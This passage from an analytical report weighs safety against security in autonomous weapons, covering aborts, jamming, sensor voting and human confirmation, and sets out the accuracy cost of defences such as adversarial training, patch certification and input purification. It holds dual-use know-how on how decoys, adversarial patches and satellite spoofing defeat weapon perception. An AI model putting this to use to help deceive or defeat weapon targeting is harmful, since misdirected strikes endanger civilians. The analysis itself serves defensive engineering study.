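Very little of this work concerns real weapons, and what exists covers only parts of the problem. The missile defence assessment that Pereira and colleagues describe was a safety analysis, and their public example is fictional. McCarthy applied Leveson's theory to a real Patriot battery, but to explain an accident that involved no enemy deception. The MQ-99 is fictional, and the drones that Carter, Walsh and their colleagues studied carry out surveillance. Simonsen and Berby, who work on a drone-swarm programme at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, used a version of STPA to study coordination between operators and drones, specifically poor communication and confusion over roles, but did not study deception.

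No joint analysis of the perception chain of a named autonomous weapon appears to be public, though unpublished ones may well exist. According to an undated biography, Sustainability Leaders Network's *William Young*, the Defense Department is widely applying a modified form of STPA-Sec to protect missions from cyber disruption. The biography is a weak source for such a broad claim, and cyber disruption need not include decoys or patterns. Armies also have a good reason to keep such analyses secret, since an enemy could use a thorough analysis of a weapon to defeat it.

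## Where safety measures and security measures conflict

Safety and security measures can conflict in an autonomous weapon, even though safety engineers and security engineers both want fewer false engagements. This shared goal suggests that whatever one group adds should help the other, and *If it is not secure, it is not safe* (StJohn-Green, 2019) defends part of that view. It cites the first reported cyber-attack on a safety instrumented system, the equipment that shuts down an industrial plant when something goes wrong, and concludes that such attacks can invalidate a safety argument unless the safeguards themselves are secure.

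That argument is persuasive, but it shows only that a safe weapon needs some security. The claim that safety and security always agree also assumes that false engagements are the only harm that matters, that a weapon is always in a safe state when it holds its fire, and that a safeguard works as well against an enemy who knows about it as against an accident. Each of these assumptions fails in some situations. *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls*, by Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, uses car brakes to illustrate how separate safety and security assessments can produce requirements that no design can satisfy together. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* (Menon and Vidalis, 2022) lists the areas where such conflicts are common, several of which apply to weapons.

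### Aborting on doubtful input

The hypothetical munition that searches a road for army trucks breaks off its attack if its two estimates of its position disagree. This rule protects villagers when the navigation system drifts, but it also gives the enemy an easier way to stop an attack. The enemy would have to transmit a false position that the munition accepts to send it to the wrong town, but only has to make the two estimates disagree to make it break off, and a crude false signal may be enough for that. Similarly, if the munition aborts whenever its camera image is poor, the enemy can stop the attack by shining a bright light at it.

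Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, in *Impact of security on safety*, found this conflict in an experimental self-driving vehicle that made an emergency stop when its cruise control failed. They treated stopping too often as a hazard in itself. An attacker who could alter the data sent to the vehicle's planning software could trigger the brake at a chosen moment, such as when the vehicle was in the middle of a junction. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers caused emergency braking and collisions in Baidu's Apollo software by injecting code into a vehicle's firmware and changing its sensor data.

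A car can usually abort safely by stopping, but a munition in flight cannot stop. It can instead dive into a field, circle until its battery runs out, fly home or destroy itself in the air. The field may have people in it, and a munition that lands intact leaves behind a live warhead and a copy of its model.

For a gun that defends a ship against missiles, holding fire can be the most dangerous option. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, which leaves little time to recheck its classification. The safe action is to shoot if the approaching object is a missile and to hold fire if it is a friendly aircraft. The gun's software therefore cannot identify the safe action until it has classified the object, and the enemy has put that classification in doubt.

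Counting only expected deaths, the gun should fire when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

where p is the probability that the object is a missile, M is the number of people who die if the gun lets a missile through, and F is the number who die if it shoots down a friendly aircraft. With M = 20 and F = 2, the gun should fire once p exceeds about 9%. For the munition over the road, suppose that each truck it lets through costs 0.1 lives on average and that a civilian van holds four people. It should attack only if the probability that the vehicle is a truck exceeds about 98%. These numbers are invented, and commanders would have to weigh law and much else besides. But they show why the same doubt has different effects. An enemy who lowers the probability from 99% to 90% has stopped the munition, while the gun still fires.

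Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security generally favours keeping people in control, but in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) he accepts that a weapon that keeps fighting after losing contact with its operators may sometimes endanger friendly forces less than one that stops. The US Department of Defense exempts autonomous weapons from its senior review if an operator supervises them, they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and they target objects rather than people.

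Engineers usually address this by replacing a single abort with a series of smaller steps. Menon and Vidalis contrast the security practice of switching off a system under attack with the safety practice of graceful degradation, in which a system loses functions gradually and keeps the essential ones. The munition could ignore the doubtful sensor, circle for a better view, and abort only at the last point where it can still turn away. Bloomfield and colleagues recommended checking that the camera feed is live and the picture is good, which would help distinguish a broken camera from an unfamiliar scene.

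According to *Safety vs. Security* (Braband and Schäbe, 2021), the decisive factor in reconciling safety and security is architecture, the way designers divide a system into parts and connect them. One pattern the paper recommends is the fail-safe system, which it takes from a railway signalling standard. This pattern works well for trains because a stopped train is usually safe.

None of these remedies helps against an enemy who can keep the munition's target classification uncertain until its battery runs out. Over a populated road, losing the munition this way is probably acceptable, although designers still have to find out how often it would abort without enemy interference. The gun's designers cannot accept the equivalent loss, so they have to tolerate some risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft.

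### The radio link

On 17 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at the reported position of a Serbian radar. An officer in the aircraft steered it using the picture from its nose. According to the account Scharre quotes, the picture became clearer 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording later showed the outline of an Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

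The radio link made that rescue possible. But an enemy can jam a link or use its transmissions to locate the weapon or its operators, and may be able to take it over and send his own commands. Serhii Beskrestnov, a defence technology adviser to the Ukrainian president, has reported that AI can make Russian strike drones less visible to Ukrainian electronic intelligence, according to UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. This is presumably because the drones need to transmit less.

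Scharre calls cutting the link to keep hackers out "a strange choice". Malware can still enter a weapon during maintenance, for example from a USB drive, and without the link nobody can retake control. Cutting the link therefore makes a takeover somewhat less likely but potentially much more harmful. This is a good answer to the fear of hacking but a weaker one to jamming, because a jammed link gives the operator no control anyway. Jamming is the main pressure in Ukraine. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones there are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

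If designers keep the link, they have to decide what the weapon does when it fails. Scharre describes three rules:

- Fail-safe: the weapon attacks only targets that people have already approved, and uses no lethal force even to defend itself.
- Fail-dangerous: it attacks only approved targets, but may use limited lethal force in self-defence.
- Fail-deadly: it may also attack new targets that nobody has approved.

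An enemy with a jammer can decide when a weapon's rule for lost communications takes effect. A fail-safe weapon won't attack new targets without approval, so jamming protects every target that its operators have not yet approved. A fail-deadly weapon keeps attacking without supervision, which may suit an enemy who has decoys ready and doesn't want anyone to look at them closely.

In 2012 the Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms be designed not to select new targets after losing communications. Its 2023 directive omits this requirement. However, a weapon designed to start selecting targets when its link fails would still count as autonomous and would normally need senior approval.

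Removing the operator link leaves a jammer nothing to attack except satellite navigation, so the enemy has more reason to target the drone's perception chain. One expert quoted by UNN says that electronic warfare cannot, in a certain sense, confuse a drone equipped with AI, because the drone heads for whatever most closely matches an image in its memory. An enemy who cannot jam the drone can therefore present it with a matching decoy, and no operator will be watching to notice signs of deception, such as a tank that has left no tracks in the mud. Reports from Ukraine so far are better evidence that jamming drives armies towards autonomy than that their enemies have responded with deception, though decoys are cheap and the incentive to use them is clear.

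There are several partial solutions. Scharre points out that communications in a contested area are rarely all or nothing. Jam-resistant radio has limited range and bandwidth, but it may be enough to send a still image to a person in a nearby vehicle and receive an approval. Another possibility is a receiver that accepts only an authenticated abort command, which would not reveal the weapon's position and which an enemy could use only to cause missed engagements. But the encryption needed for authentication adds delay and can fail. Menon and Vidalis note that some defences add random delays so that an attacker cannot learn a secret key by timing the calculations. Safety engineers plan for the longest time a calculation could take, and an abort command sent three seconds before impact leaves little time for such delays.

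Limits on how long and where a weapon can operate reduce harm even without a communications link. The HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars, flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours and may be impossible to recall. Scharre observes that a faulty Harpy therefore has far more chances to find a wrong target, even if its seeker and warhead are no worse. The 2023 directive added a geographic limit to the earlier time limit, and Scharre (2023) takes this to rule out weapons that are unbounded in time or area. The time limit is harder to defeat because it needs only a working clock, while the area limit depends on position data that an enemy may have falsified.

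Designers still have to choose whether a weapon under heavy jamming aborts its attack or continues with nobody able to stop it. They avoid this choice with a defensive gun that has a crew beside it, because the controls are wired and someone can physically disable the gun if it fires at the wrong targets.

### Another sensor, another way in

Safety engineers add sensors so that one can compensate if another fails. Menon and Vidalis warn that an attacker can undermine this protection, as happened when the deception acted on both of the munition's sensors. A second sensor can also help an attacker who is able to deceive only one of the two.

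Suppose that an attacker has a 20% chance of deceiving any one sensor, whether he wants a false positive or a false negative, and that his attempts on different sensors succeed independently. His chance of deceiving the weapon depends on how it combines the sensors' outputs.

| Rule for attacking | Enemy causes a false engagement | Enemy causes a missed engagement |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor confirms | 20% | 20% |
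| Both of two sensors confirm | 4% | 36% |
| Either of two sensors confirms | 36% | 4% |
| At least two of three sensors confirm | 10.4% | 10.4% |

Requiring two sensors to agree makes false engagements much rarer, but it also lets an enemy stop an attack by deceiving either one. Using three sensors with a majority vote reduces both risks but adds weight, power consumption and cost. The advantage disappears if all three sensors share a weakness, and an enemy who knows about the vote will look for one.

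Each new sensor also brings its own software and suppliers. Using diverse components improves safety because the same fault is unlikely to affect all of them, but each additional supply chain gives an attacker another place to insert something harmful. Radar also emits signals that an enemy can detect. A second sensor doesn't help if an attacker can alter the data after it leaves both sensors. The firmware attack that Curran and colleagues describe worked against both lidar-only systems and systems that combined lidar with a camera, because it altered the data inside the vehicle.

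Menon and Vidalis recommend defence in depth, a principle that safety and security engineers already accept. When safety and security conflict, designers favour one, then add a layer of protection to cover the weakness this leaves. If they add a second sensor, for example, they could give it a separate processor and check that its data arrived unaltered. Menon and Vidalis had not yet tested the idea in a case study when they proposed it.

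The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, comes close to this approach. Its radars track incoming rounds, and its software automatically marks a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft. A person then verifies each target before the system may fire. The data on friendly aircraft can only forbid a shot, so a position error could block a needed shot or fail to prevent a bad one, but could not select a target. An enemy who made the system register a friendly aircraft that wasn't there might still open a gap in the defence. More sensors can reduce false engagements at the expense of more missed ones, or the reverse, and sometimes reduce both, but somebody has to decide which error the enemy may find easier to cause.

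### A person who sees the same deceived image

People often suggest human confirmation as the first safeguard against deception. Its value depends on whether the person has information that the software lacks and, as with two sensors, on how often a deception that fools the software also fools the person.

Suppose the software classifies a deception as a target 40% of the time, and a human operator must then approve the attack. If the deception is a good inflatable tank, the operator also sees a tank on the screen and might approve 90% of those attacks, so 36% of the decoys would lead to an approved attack. If the deception is a computed pattern that makes the software classify a bus as a tank, the operator sees a bus and might approve only 5%, so the overall rate would be 2%. An analyst who tested human confirmation only against computed patterns, and assumed it worked equally well against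 decoys, would underestimate the rate of approved attacks on decoys by a factor of 18.

Other deceptions get past the operator in different ways. If a pattern hides a truck from the detector and the operator sees only the objects the software marked, the operator never gets to assess the truck. If a false satellite signal has shifted the weapon's position, the operator may see an accurate picture of an army truck beside a map that shows the wrong town.

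The crew of the Patriot that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had the same difficulty without any enemy deception, because they relied on the same missing radio reply that had misled the computer. Scharre warns that operators who trust such a system too much are in the loop "in name only". He still thinks the Patriot operators were useful, because they stopped the system once its errors became apparent and so prevented many more losses. He also argues that thousands of identical weapons might all make the same mistake at once, which is very unlikely with thousands of people.

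That is a good reason to keep people involved, but it does not show that operators provide independent confirmation. An operator can prevent a second false engagement only if news of the first arrives in time. If 20 drones dive on 20 decoy-like civilian vehicles within a few seconds, the operator cannot learn of one attack in time to stop the next.

To make the check independent, designers need to give the operator information from outside the deceived part of the perception chain, such as a picture from another drone or a report from troops nearby. Showing the raw image before the software's label might also help, since the label could bias the operator. But each addition takes time and usually requires more communication, which brings back the security problem of the link. A security engineer may want to send one small encrypted image, while a safety engineer wants enough video to show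 whether the tank moves.

American doctrine may be moving towards a weaker form of human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report that targeting principles revised in April 2026 describe future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon says that a human remains in the loop for critical operational decisions. Monitoring is more demanding than approval in one respect, because the attack goes ahead if the operator notices nothing. No display fully solves the problem when the only available evidence is the image that deceived the system. The operator can then refuse to approve anything doubtful, but the enemy could stop attacks by creating doubt, as it could with an automatic abort.

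### Fast updates, tested versions and readable records

Once an enemy has captured a munition and computed a pattern that makes its model misclassify targets, the munition's users want to replace the model quickly, but safety engineers want to keep the version they have tested. Retraining a neural network can change its output for any image, so a model retrained to resist the pattern may have become worse at distinguishing tractors from tanks.

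Suppose the enemy needs six weeks to turn a captured munition into a working countermeasure, and the munition's users need ten weeks to retrain and retest its model. If the users notice the countermeasure at once and the enemy has to start again after each update, the munition is vulnerable for 10 weeks in every 16, or about 63% of the time. Cutting the ten weeks to two reduces this to 2 weeks in every 8, or 25%, but leaves much less time to find new faults in the retrained model.

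The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires both speed and testing. Before fielding, officials must verify that developers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Testers must then confirm that any change has not degraded critical safety features, and a weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms or the countermeasures it is likely to face differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval. Senior officials can request a waiver of the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no time for retesting, so whoever runs the programme must decide how to balance speed against testing. Pressure for speed is also growing elsewhere in the Pentagon. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September.

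Mugarza Inchausti's thesis on safety-critical systems that cannot be switched off for repairs describes one engineering remedy. His framework, Cetratus, runs new software in quarantine and monitors it until there is enough evidence to trust it. The person who starts an update cannot complete it until an auditor ratifies it. An army could run a new classifier beside the old one on reconnaissance flights, without letting the new one control a weapon, and compare their outputs. This would probably reveal ordinary faults, such as the new classifier being much worse at recognizing tractors, but little about an enemy's next deception, which may not appear until the new classifier is in use.

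Designers can also keep the time limit, the permitted area and the abort command in a small, fixed program, separate from the classifier. Testers would then have less to repeat each time developers update the classifier. They would still have to retest the classifier itself, because the weapon could attack the wrong target inside the permitted area without breaking any of the fixed limits.

Encrypting a weapon's records keeps them from an enemy, but it can also keep them from investigators after something has gone wrong. Investigators could read the unencrypted computer from the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia, but so could a developer looking for ways to deceive the drones. The Department of Defense wants both protection against tampering and technology that the relevant personnel can audit. Ordinary public-key encryption can resolve much of this conflict. The weapon carries a key that can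 only encrypt its records, and the investigators keep the decryption key somewhere safe. An enemy who recovers the recorder then can't read the records, provided that the weapon has erased its unencrypted copies. The records still have to survive the explosion, and an outside investigator can read them only if the weapon's owner cooperates.

Even with readable records, the owner must still decide what to publish. Menon and Vidalis note that safety engineers encourage people to share information about accidents and near misses, while security engineers restrict details that could expose other systems to the same attack. They add that defenders sometimes let a cyber-attack continue to study it, whereas safety engineers see no benefit in letting harm continue. If an army discovers why its munitions mistake a certain kind of bus for a truck, it could warn bus drivers, but doing so would also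 reveal to the enemy which buses to use. It could instead withdraw the munition until it has a tested fix. This would protect the passengers and keep the flaw secret, but the enemy's trucks would get through in the meantime.

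## What resistance to spoofing costs in performance

Designers can make an autonomous weapon harder to deceive, but no single defence works against every kind of deception, and most defences make the weapon worse at something else. A drone whose software ignores suspicious parts of an image may overlook a real tank behind a branch, and a drone with a second sensor can carry less battery weight.

### Measuring performance

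Five quantities describe how well a weapon's perception works. The detection rate is the share of real targets that it recognises, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other objects that it mistakes for targets. Range is the distance at which it can tell the two apart. Speed is the number of images it can process each second, which determines how far it flies before it reaches a decision. Resource use is the onboard computing, power and weight that the equipment needs. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues use a similar list for civil systems, scoring defences on real-time capability, resource efficiency, adaptability to new threats and how easily people can interpret them.

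Most research on defences instead reports a single figure, the share of test images that the software classifies correctly. Researchers call this clean accuracy when nobody has tampered with the images. It doesn't distinguish between missing a target and mistaking another object for one, which is an important difference for a weapon. Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets, and attacks everything it classifies as a target.

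| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Targets attacked | Other objects attacked | Share of attacks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 9 | 19.8 | 31% |
| 0.7 | 0.001 | 7 | 1 | 88% |

More than half of the attacks by the drone in the first row are false engagements, despite its apparent accuracy, because other objects outnumber targets by 99 to one. Adding one percentage point to its false-alarm rate doubles the number of wrong attacks, while losing one point of detection hardly changes the result. The drone in the last row misses two more targets than the first but wrongly attacks about nine fewer objects. A defence that lowers accuracy by one point could therefore do almost no harm or a great deal, depending on whether the new errors are missed targets or false alarms.

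### Ordinary loss and worst-case loss

Developers train a classifier by adjusting its weights, written θ, to reduce a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the output f(x) for an image x gets further from the correct label y. Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimise

average of ℓ(f(x), y)

over the training images. To resist deception, developers can instead minimise

average of [ the largest ℓ(f(x + δ), y) for any δ in Δ ]

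where δ is a change to the image and Δ is the set of changes that they assume an enemy can make. For any given model, the second quantity is at least as large as the first, because the enemy can always choose to change nothing. The trade-off arises because the weights that minimise one usually don't minimise the other.

In an invented example, a classifier can use two clues, outline and paint, to tell army trucks from civilian ones. Outline identifies 90% of trucks correctly, and the enemy cannot alter it. Paint identifies 97% correctly, but the enemy can repaint a truck. Ordinary training favours paint, so the classifier is wrong 3% of the time, or 100% of the time if the enemy repaints every truck to mislead it. Worst-case training favours outline, so the classifier is wrong 10% of the time whether or not the trucks are repainted. Resistance to spoofing therefore lowers accuracy on trucks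 that have not been repainted by seven percentage points, and more photographs of the same trucks would not recover the loss.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often the enemy repaints. If a defence costs C points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains G points on deceptive ones, it reduces the total number of errors when the share of deceptive images exceeds

C / (C + G)

Here C is 7 and G is 90, so the outline is the better clue once the enemy repaints more than about 7% of the trucks. The formula wrongly counts all errors as equally bad. It also treats the enemy's behaviour as fixed, but a low rate of deception might only mean that the defence is working.

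Some researchers think such a trade-off is unavoidable. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on finding unusual events in video, calls it "intrinsic to robust optimization" and cites earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. In the paper's tests, a training method that weighs the two losses against each other raised clean accuracy slightly but noticeably reduced resistance to attack. The truck example supports this view because the most informative clue is one the enemy can change.

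But the argument depends on how much the attacker can change. If every image of a tank differs from every image of a tractor by more than twice the largest change he can make, then assigning each image to the closest class gives no errors, even under attack. Any trade-off must then come from too little data or poor training, and developers can reduce it. Adding an accurate clue that is hard to alter, such as engine sound, would have the same effect in the truck example.

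Both arguments are valid but describe different situations. A weapon probably faces the harder one more often than a laboratory classifier does. From far away, a tank and a tractor are each a few pixels across and look much alike, and an enemy who owns the vehicle can cover most of it.

### Training on deceptive images

Adversarial training tries to reduce the worst-case loss directly. For each training image, the software searches for the permitted change that most increases the loss, then adjusts the model to classify the altered image correctly. This makes training slow, but the finished model runs only once per image, so the weapon needs no extra computing in flight. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) confirms this for a recent variant.

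Making a classifier resistant to spoofing usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected published results for 186 adversarially trained image classifiers and compared nearly all of them with undefended models of the same or a closely related design. He used a related design for about half, because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

| Test images and permitted change | Clean accuracy of trained models | Their accuracy under attack | Average clean accuracy lost |
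|---|---|---|---|
| 10 categories, each pixel value by up to 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| 10 categories, small total change to the image | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| 100 categories, each pixel value by up to 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| 1,000 categories, each pixel value by up to 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The accuracy of undefended models typically falls to about zero under such attacks, so the training improves it greatly. For the first row, C is about 8 and G about 53, and the training reduces total errors if the enemy alters more than roughly one image in eight. These attacks make barely noticeable changes to pixels all over the image, which an enemy on the ground cannot do to a drone's camera. The table is therefore better evidence of the accuracy lost through this training than of the accuracy a weapon would gain from it.

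*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that object detectors also lost accuracy under every adversarial training scheme it reviewed. A redesigned detector did better, but still scored at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones. *LipSSD* (2026) adds that adversarial training usually depends on a particular kind of attack, so it may not protect against others.

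The study closest to an armed drone's task is more encouraging. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find cars from above with fewer than 1,000 labelled images, a realistic number for an army that has just encountered a new enemy vehicle. Standard adversarial training was unstable with so little data, so they instead blacked out the background of the training images, which forced the detector to rely on the car itself, and put patches of random pixels on the cars. They restored some normal backgrounds in a final round of training, because a detector trained only on cars against black tends to report anything that isn't black as a car.

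The table gives the detector's average confidence that a car is present. Detectors usually report an object when this exceeds 0.50.

| Test | Ordinary training | Hardened training |
|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, digital patch computed against that detector | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Street, printed patch computed against another detector | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Motion blur, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
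| Motion blur, printed patch | 0.23 | 0.59 |

In clear images the defence barely reduces performance, since 0.92 is still far above the threshold. Performance drops more when the image is blurred, as it is when a drone dives steeply. An average of 0.65, with the wide spread that Wang and colleagues report, probably means that the detector misses a fair number of unprotected cars. A designer who tested the hardened detector only in good conditions would not see this drop.

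The protection weakened when Wang and colleagues improved their own attack, and average confidence fell to 0.48, just below the threshold. The main street test used only 63 images. But the method also worked on a detector that needs 5 megabytes of storage instead of 241, without losing confidence on clean images. It could therefore suit a cheap drone with a small computer.

Better training methods are also reducing the loss in performance. In Bunzel's data, the gap between models trained to resist attacks and undefended models has narrowed over the years, and two of the trained models slightly outperformed their undefended counterparts. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tests a new training method on software that works out where a camera is by matching its view to stored pictures, much as the drones at Zaporizhzhia reportedly stayed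 on course. With this method, two models found the right place in 47% and 55% of attacked images, while their accuracy on clean images fell by under 5 points. Plain adversarial training eventually achieved somewhat higher resistance, but it overtook the new method only after losing 14 and 13 points on clean images, so the new method made the trade-off much smaller but did not remove it.

### Proof against a patch

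A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the result for a given image. The guarantee holds even against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, as long as the enemy stays within the assumptions of the proof. An empirical defence such as adversarial training may fail against such an attack.

PatchCleanser, a method from 2022, covers parts of the image with square masks, one at a time. The masks are large enough, and close enough together, that at least one of them completely hides any patch of a given size, wherever it is. The software classifies the image once with each mask and accepts the result if all the classifications agree. If they don't, it adds a second mask to the images whose classification was in the minority. If the first mask already hides the patch, only genuine pixels remain, so the classification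 should stay the same wherever the second mask goes. A wrong classification that depends on the patch should change when the second mask hides it.

To certify an image, testers check that the classifier gives the correct answer on the clean image under every pair of masks. If it does, they have proved that no patch of that size could change the final answer.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested a masking defence on German road signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With an ordinary classifier, they could certify only 4.8% of the signs. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the number that distinguishes a 30 from an 80. When they trained the classifier on masked signs, the share rose to 60.0%. With the defence on, accuracy on signs without patches was 93.7%, compared with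 99.2% for an ordinary classifier with no defence. The error rate was therefore about eight times as high, at 6.3% instead of 0.8%.

Against actual computed patches, the defended classifier was right 85.7% of the time and the undefended one 76.6%. By the earlier formula, the defence reduces total errors only if more than 38% of signs carry a patch. The test probably understates the defence's benefit, because the researchers placed the patches at random and an enemy would choose the most damaging positions. The defended classifier's proven accuracy floor of 60% would still hold in that case. The patches were digital, and the researchers trained each version only once.

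Road signs may be an unusually hard case, because much of their meaning depends on a small symbol. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on photographs in 1,000 categories, with patches covering 2% of the image. Military vehicles could resemble either case, because a tank is recognisable from many of its parts, but a mask over the gun might make it look like an armoured recovery vehicle.

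Computing time is the larger obstacle for a drone. Saxena and colleagues used 36 masks, which gives 666 combinations of one or two. At an assumed 5 milliseconds per classification, trying the 36 single masks takes 0.18 seconds, during which a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers about 5 metres. If the single masks all give the same result, the software has its answer. If they don't, the image is suspicious and the software may have to try all 666 combinations, which takes 3.3 seconds, during which the drone covers 100 metres.

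*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls PatchCleanser impractical for real-time use for this reason. Its method needs only one round, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than to its square. The paper reports that this method certifies up to 13.4 percentage points more images than PatchCleanser, with clean accuracy almost the same as an undefended model's. Other methods, including *PatchDEMUX* (2025), have settings that let users trade some resistance for speed.

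All of these proofs assume a maximum patch size, but the enemy decides how big to make the patch. A patch covering a truck's roof would fill much more than 2.4% of an image cropped to the truck. The methods described so far also classify an image of one object, whereas a weapon has to find its targets first. *LipSSD* describes certified defences for detection as at an early stage. Wang and colleagues note that a certified detector called ObjectSeeker fails against large or multiple patches. They consider another technique, randomised smoothing, impractical for detection because it classifies thousands of noisy copies of each frame and takes a vote.

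Proofs that cover more than one image at a time are further from practical use. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) calculated how far a network's output could move when its input changed by a limited amount, but their example was a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. They explain that proving such a limit for every possible input is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it efficiently in all cases.

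### Cleaning and checking the input

Another approach, purification, leaves the classifier unchanged and alters the image before it is classified. It adds random noise to the image, then uses a second model, trained on normal pictures, to remove the noise. This is meant to remove the enemy's changes while preserving the main features, but it also removes some genuine detail.

*Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes tests of a fast version called VisionGuard, intended for drones and other machines with small computers. On aerial photographs, an undefended classifier was 87.1% accurate, but its accuracy fell to zero under a strong attack. With VisionGuard, accuracy was 63.0% under the same attack and 70.9% on clean images. This 16-point loss on clean images is larger than that of most adversarially trained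 models, and the defence reduces total errors only if the enemy attacks more than about one image in five.

VisionGuard was originally developed for speed. The researchers ran three versions on a Jetson Xavier NX, an older computer from the same family as the one found in the Russian drones.

| Purification method | Speed on tiny images | Clean accuracy on tiny images | Speed on larger images |
|---|---|---|---|
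| Standard | 0.21 per second | 87.2% | 0.005 per second |
| VisionGuard | 5.14 per second | 89.8% | 0.13 per second |
| VisionGuard, compressed | 8.11 per second | 80.6% | 0.32 per second |

Without a defence, clean accuracy on the tiny images was 93.8%. The compressed version of VisionGuard is about 40 times as fast as the standard method, but it loses another nine points of accuracy compared with the full version. On larger images, even the fastest version takes three seconds per image. A newer computer would help, but the drone has to run its detector on the same machine.

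The resistance figures may also be too favourable. Pikoulis and colleagues attribute some of VisionGuard's success to its hiding the gradients, which an attacker uses to work out which way to change each pixel. An attack can then fail even though a successful change exists, and a different search method might find that change. The tests again altered pixels directly and did not use anything an enemy could print.

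Other filters search for the patch and paint over it. They often do little harm to clean images. SaliSAM, which the same report describes, spoiled between 1% and 2.4% of them. When a single patch had spoiled photographs of people, SaliSAM restored the correct result in 86% of cases, but it restored only 37% in a more varied set of photographs with patches on several objects. In tests by Wang, Lau and colleagues, a leading filter of this type left average confidence on clean images at 0.94 or above but gave little protection against a patch computed to defeat the detector. In one scene, the filter found and covered only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car.

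These filters rely on the patch looking unusual, but an enemy may not need an unusual patch. In another test that Pikoulis and colleagues report, plain grey squares lowered a drone detector's average precision from 0.99 to 0.17, and many legitimate roofs look similar to those squares.

### Agreement between sensors

A weapon with two kinds of sensor can require that both detect a target, or that at least one does. Suppose each sensor detects 90% of targets and has a 1% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent.

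| Situation | Both must agree | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts an ordinary target | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Accepts an ordinary object that is not a target | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Accepts a target after camouflage has cut one sensor's detection rate to 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Accepts a decoy that fools one sensor with probability 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.901 |

Each entry for "both" is the product of the two sensors' rates. Each entry for "either" is one minus the chance that both sensors reject the object. The "both" rule resists decoys and the "either" rule resists camouflage, but each has a drawback even when no enemy is trying to deceive the weapon. If both sensors must agree, the weapon misses 19% of ordinary targets, compared with 10% for a single sensor. In the earlier flight over 1,000 objects, about 99% of its attacks would be correct under the "both" rule, but only a third under the "either"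 rule.

Designers can recover some of the lost detections by lowering each sensor's confidence threshold, because requiring the sensors to agree keeps false alarms rare. If this raised each sensor's detection rate to 0.95 and its false-alarm rate to 0.03, the pair would detect 90% of targets, as many as one sensor did before, with a false-alarm rate of 0.0009 instead of 0.01. However, the decoy would succeed with probability 0.027, three times as often as under the stricter thresholds.

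These figures assume that the enemy deceives one sensor at a time. A patch that affects both an ordinary and a thermal camera removes most of the benefit, but the weapon still has to carry both cameras. Requiring the sensors to agree also shortens the range at which the weapon can recognise a target to that of the weaker sensor. If a camera can recognise a truck at 800 metres and a thermal sensor only at 500, a drone flying towards it at 30 metres per second has to wait another ten seconds before it can decide. Researchers seem to have measured this loss of performance much less often than the loss from adversarial training, perhaps because it depends heavily on the sensors, aircraft and weather.

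### Spoofing detectors and false aborts

A spoofing detector checks for signs that a signal is false. In satellite navigation, these include a sudden increase in signal strength, signals from different satellites all arriving from the same direction, and a jump in the reported position that is further than the weapon could have flown. Detection needs little computing, and some of these checks need no extra equipment. The main drawback is false alarms, because worn antennas and reflections from buildings can produce the same signs.

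A small error rate adds up over a flight. If the detector has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm each time it checks, and the weapon checks 30 times and aborts at the first alarm, the chance of an unnecessary abort is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

so the weapon abandons about 45% of missions in which nobody tried to deceive it. If it destroys itself when it aborts, its users have to launch 1.8 weapons for each one that completes its flight.

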